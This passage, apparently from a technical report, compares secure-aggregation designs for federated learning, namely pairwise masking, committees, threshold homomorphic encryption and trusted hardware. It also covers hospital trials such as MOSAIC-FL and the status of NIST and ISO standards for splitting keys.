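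If the cloud company is allowed to read the model, pairwise masking is enough. Masking could also hide the total if every hospital added a common mask, drawn from a seed that only the hospitals hold. In the example, an extra 2,600 from each client would turn the total of 28 into 7,828, and each client would subtract 7,800. A hospital that leaked the seed would expose only totals. This is an untested sketch, and a real system would use a prime modulus and a new common mask every round. But it would send a quarter as much data as the multi-secret-key protocol and would still work if clients dropped out, so hospitals that will only need averaging should compare it with that protocol before committing to HE.

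### Millions of phones

Suppose a company trains a keyboard model on several million phones and picks 10,000 of them for each round. A shared key won't work, because any phone's owner could extract it. The phones can't hold long-lived key shares either, since most would be offline when the company needed them. The shares have to go to a small committee, either chosen for one round, as in OPA, or kept fixed, as in Willow.

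Perhaps a fifth of the phones will lose their connection during the round. If a fifth of the committee drops out, OPA requires that fewer than 13% of its members be corrupt. Choosing the committee at random makes this fairly safe. If 5% of all phones are corrupt, a committee of 100 has about a one in 50 million chance of including more than 20 corrupt members.

That figure assumes that the selection is random and the phones are real. A company that controls the register of phones can enrol fake ones and fill the committee with them. It can also add one real phone's update to 9,999 fake updates whose values it knows, then subtract those to recover the real one. The most plausible collusion is therefore between the server and the company's own fake phones. Differential privacy limits the damage only if each phone adds enough noise to protect its own update without relying on the others.

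A company that will ship the model has to see the total of the updates, so hiding that total from it with homomorphic encryption gains nothing. A committee design with differential privacy fits best when the operator enrols phones honestly but shouldn't see individual updates.

If the operator might be dishonest about enrolment, someone independent has to hold the shares. A second organisation could run a server in place of the committee, and the IETF, which sets internet standards, has a related protocol in draft. Wood's *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* describes how several parties can together collect aggregate data without any of them seeing an individual's contribution. Trusted hardware is attractive when the phones are too weak for the work or the model is too large for them, provided that users are willing to trust the chip maker instead of a committee.

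The next table compares the arrangements for L clients and a threshold of t, assuming that everyone follows the protocol. It leaves out what colluders learn by subtracting their own updates from the total.

| Arrangement | Clients that may vanish mid-round | Who reads the total | Who could expose one client's update | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | Any number | The clients | The aggregator and any one client | A few institutions, an outside server and no likely collusion |
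| Threshold HE, all shares needed | None | Whoever collects the partial decryptions | Nobody without that client's help | Reliable institutions that need more than sums |
| Threshold HE, any t shares | Up to L − t | Whoever collects the partial decryptions | The aggregator and any t clients | Institutions that drop out |
| Multi-secret-key protocol | None | Whoever collects the decryption values | Nobody without that client's help | Reliable institutions that only average |
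| Independent keys with ring masks (SMHE) | Any number, if the others decrypt again | The aggregator | The aggregator and the client's two neighbours | Parties that barely know each other |
| Pairwise masking | Up to L − t | The aggregator | The aggregator and any t clients | Up to about a thousand clients |
| Committee | Any number, plus some of the committee | The aggregator | The aggregator and enough of the committee | Millions of phones |
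| Trusted hardware | Any number | Whoever the program sends it to | Anyone who breaks the chip or subverts its maker | Weak devices or large models |

### What hospitals have tried

Threshold HE has been tested mainly in medical research. In 2021 David Froelicher and colleagues, including two co-authors of the scheme behind Lattigo, used it to reproduce two published studies that had pooled their data. One was a survival analysis of cancer patients and the other a search for genetic variants linked to a disease trait. The federated versions gave accurate results without revealing any intermediate data.

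MOSAIC-FL, from July 2026, extends this to training neural networks on genomic data. At each site, one container runs the cryptography, another trains the model, and a third, the orchestrator, handles all outside communication. The cryptography and training containers can't contact each other, so a flaw in the training code shouldn't expose the key share. The clients exchange partial decryptions directly with each other, and the server never sees the model.

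Largillier and colleagues tested it on two models with four simulated clients, any three of which could decrypt together. One model, with 428,000 weights, recognised handwritten characters. The other, with 679,000, classified breast cancers into subtypes from the activity of about 20,000 genes, using a public database that they divided among the clients.

| Average time per round | Without encryption | With threshold CKKS |
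|---|---|---|
| Handwriting model | 10.6 s | 17.3 s |
| Breast-cancer model | 159.2 s | 167.1 s |

Both models matched the accuracy of unencrypted training over 100 rounds. Encryption made the short rounds 64% longer and the long ones 5% longer. Communication slowed as the number of clients grew, taking 14.2 seconds per round with 16 clients and a threshold of nine. All the sites ran on one computer, so real hospital networks would be slower. The larger model is a twenty-fourth the size of the one in the cost benchmark.

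The accuracy result also casts doubt on how well the key is protected. Largillier and colleagues say they add enough smudging noise to stop the 2024 attacks, but their decryption formula draws that noise from the ordinary noise distribution. Their CKKS scale is 2⁴⁵, so even if the noise in the encrypted total were only about 1,000, smudging noise 2⁶⁴ times larger would leave an error of about half a billion in every weight. The models trained normally, so the smudging noise must have been far smaller. Renewing the key every round limits the harm, but a hospital that wanted the full 2⁶⁴ margin would need a much larger scale.

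Anyone building a similar system can start from Lattigo or OpenFHE, which both support threshold versions of BFV, BGV and CKKS. Largillier and colleagues list the popular federated-learning frameworks Flower, FATE and PySyft as having single-key HE, built in or through a plug-in, but no threshold HE.

### Standards for splitting keys

No standards body has yet standardised threshold HE. The nearest effort is NIST's call for multi-party threshold schemes, released in final form on 20 January 2026. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) is meant to gather public reference material, which NIST will analyse in a report that may recommend further steps. Submissions must include a security proof against parties that actively cheat, a stricter requirement than most of the federated schemes meet. They must also discuss how to recover when attackers corrupt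 key-holders one after another.

By October 2026, teams had submitted 60 preview write-ups, a compulsory first step. NIST lists five teams in the category for fully homomorphic encryption: PANTHERIA, Zama, Kryptallage, MOZI and Tulva. Tulva's is the 16-of-512 design described earlier. PANTHERIA and Zama have declared patents or pending patents that may apply. The next step is to submit full packages with a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. NIST's page gives no deadline for these.

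Work on HE itself is further along. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for Paillier and a form of ElGamal in 2019 and confirmed it in October 2024, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 18033-6:2019* (2019), a page from Serbia's standards institute. A newer series, ISO/IEC 28033, covers the lattice-based schemes in four parts:

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
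| 1 | General concepts and security models | Draft, out for comment and voting |
| 2 | BFV and BGV | Draft, voting closed |
| 3 | CKKS | Draft, voting closed on 27 March 2026 |
| 4 | Schemes that compute with look-up tables | Final draft, awaiting approval |

According to ISO, the first part of ISO/IEC 28033 does not cover checking that the server computed the right function, so it does not address the problem of a cheating aggregator. The scopes of the second part and of the CKKS part, ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 28033-3*, cover mechanisms and parameters. None of the three scopes mentions splitting a key. ISO says the fourth part is the closest to publication, but threshold BFV and CKKS depend on the second and third parts.

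A new ISO project on HE for clinical genomic data, approved on 29 September 2026, also leaves the question open. Its scope, as given in ISS's *ISO/AWI 26501*, excludes key management on the grounds that other international standards cover it, but none yet covers a key split among hospitals.
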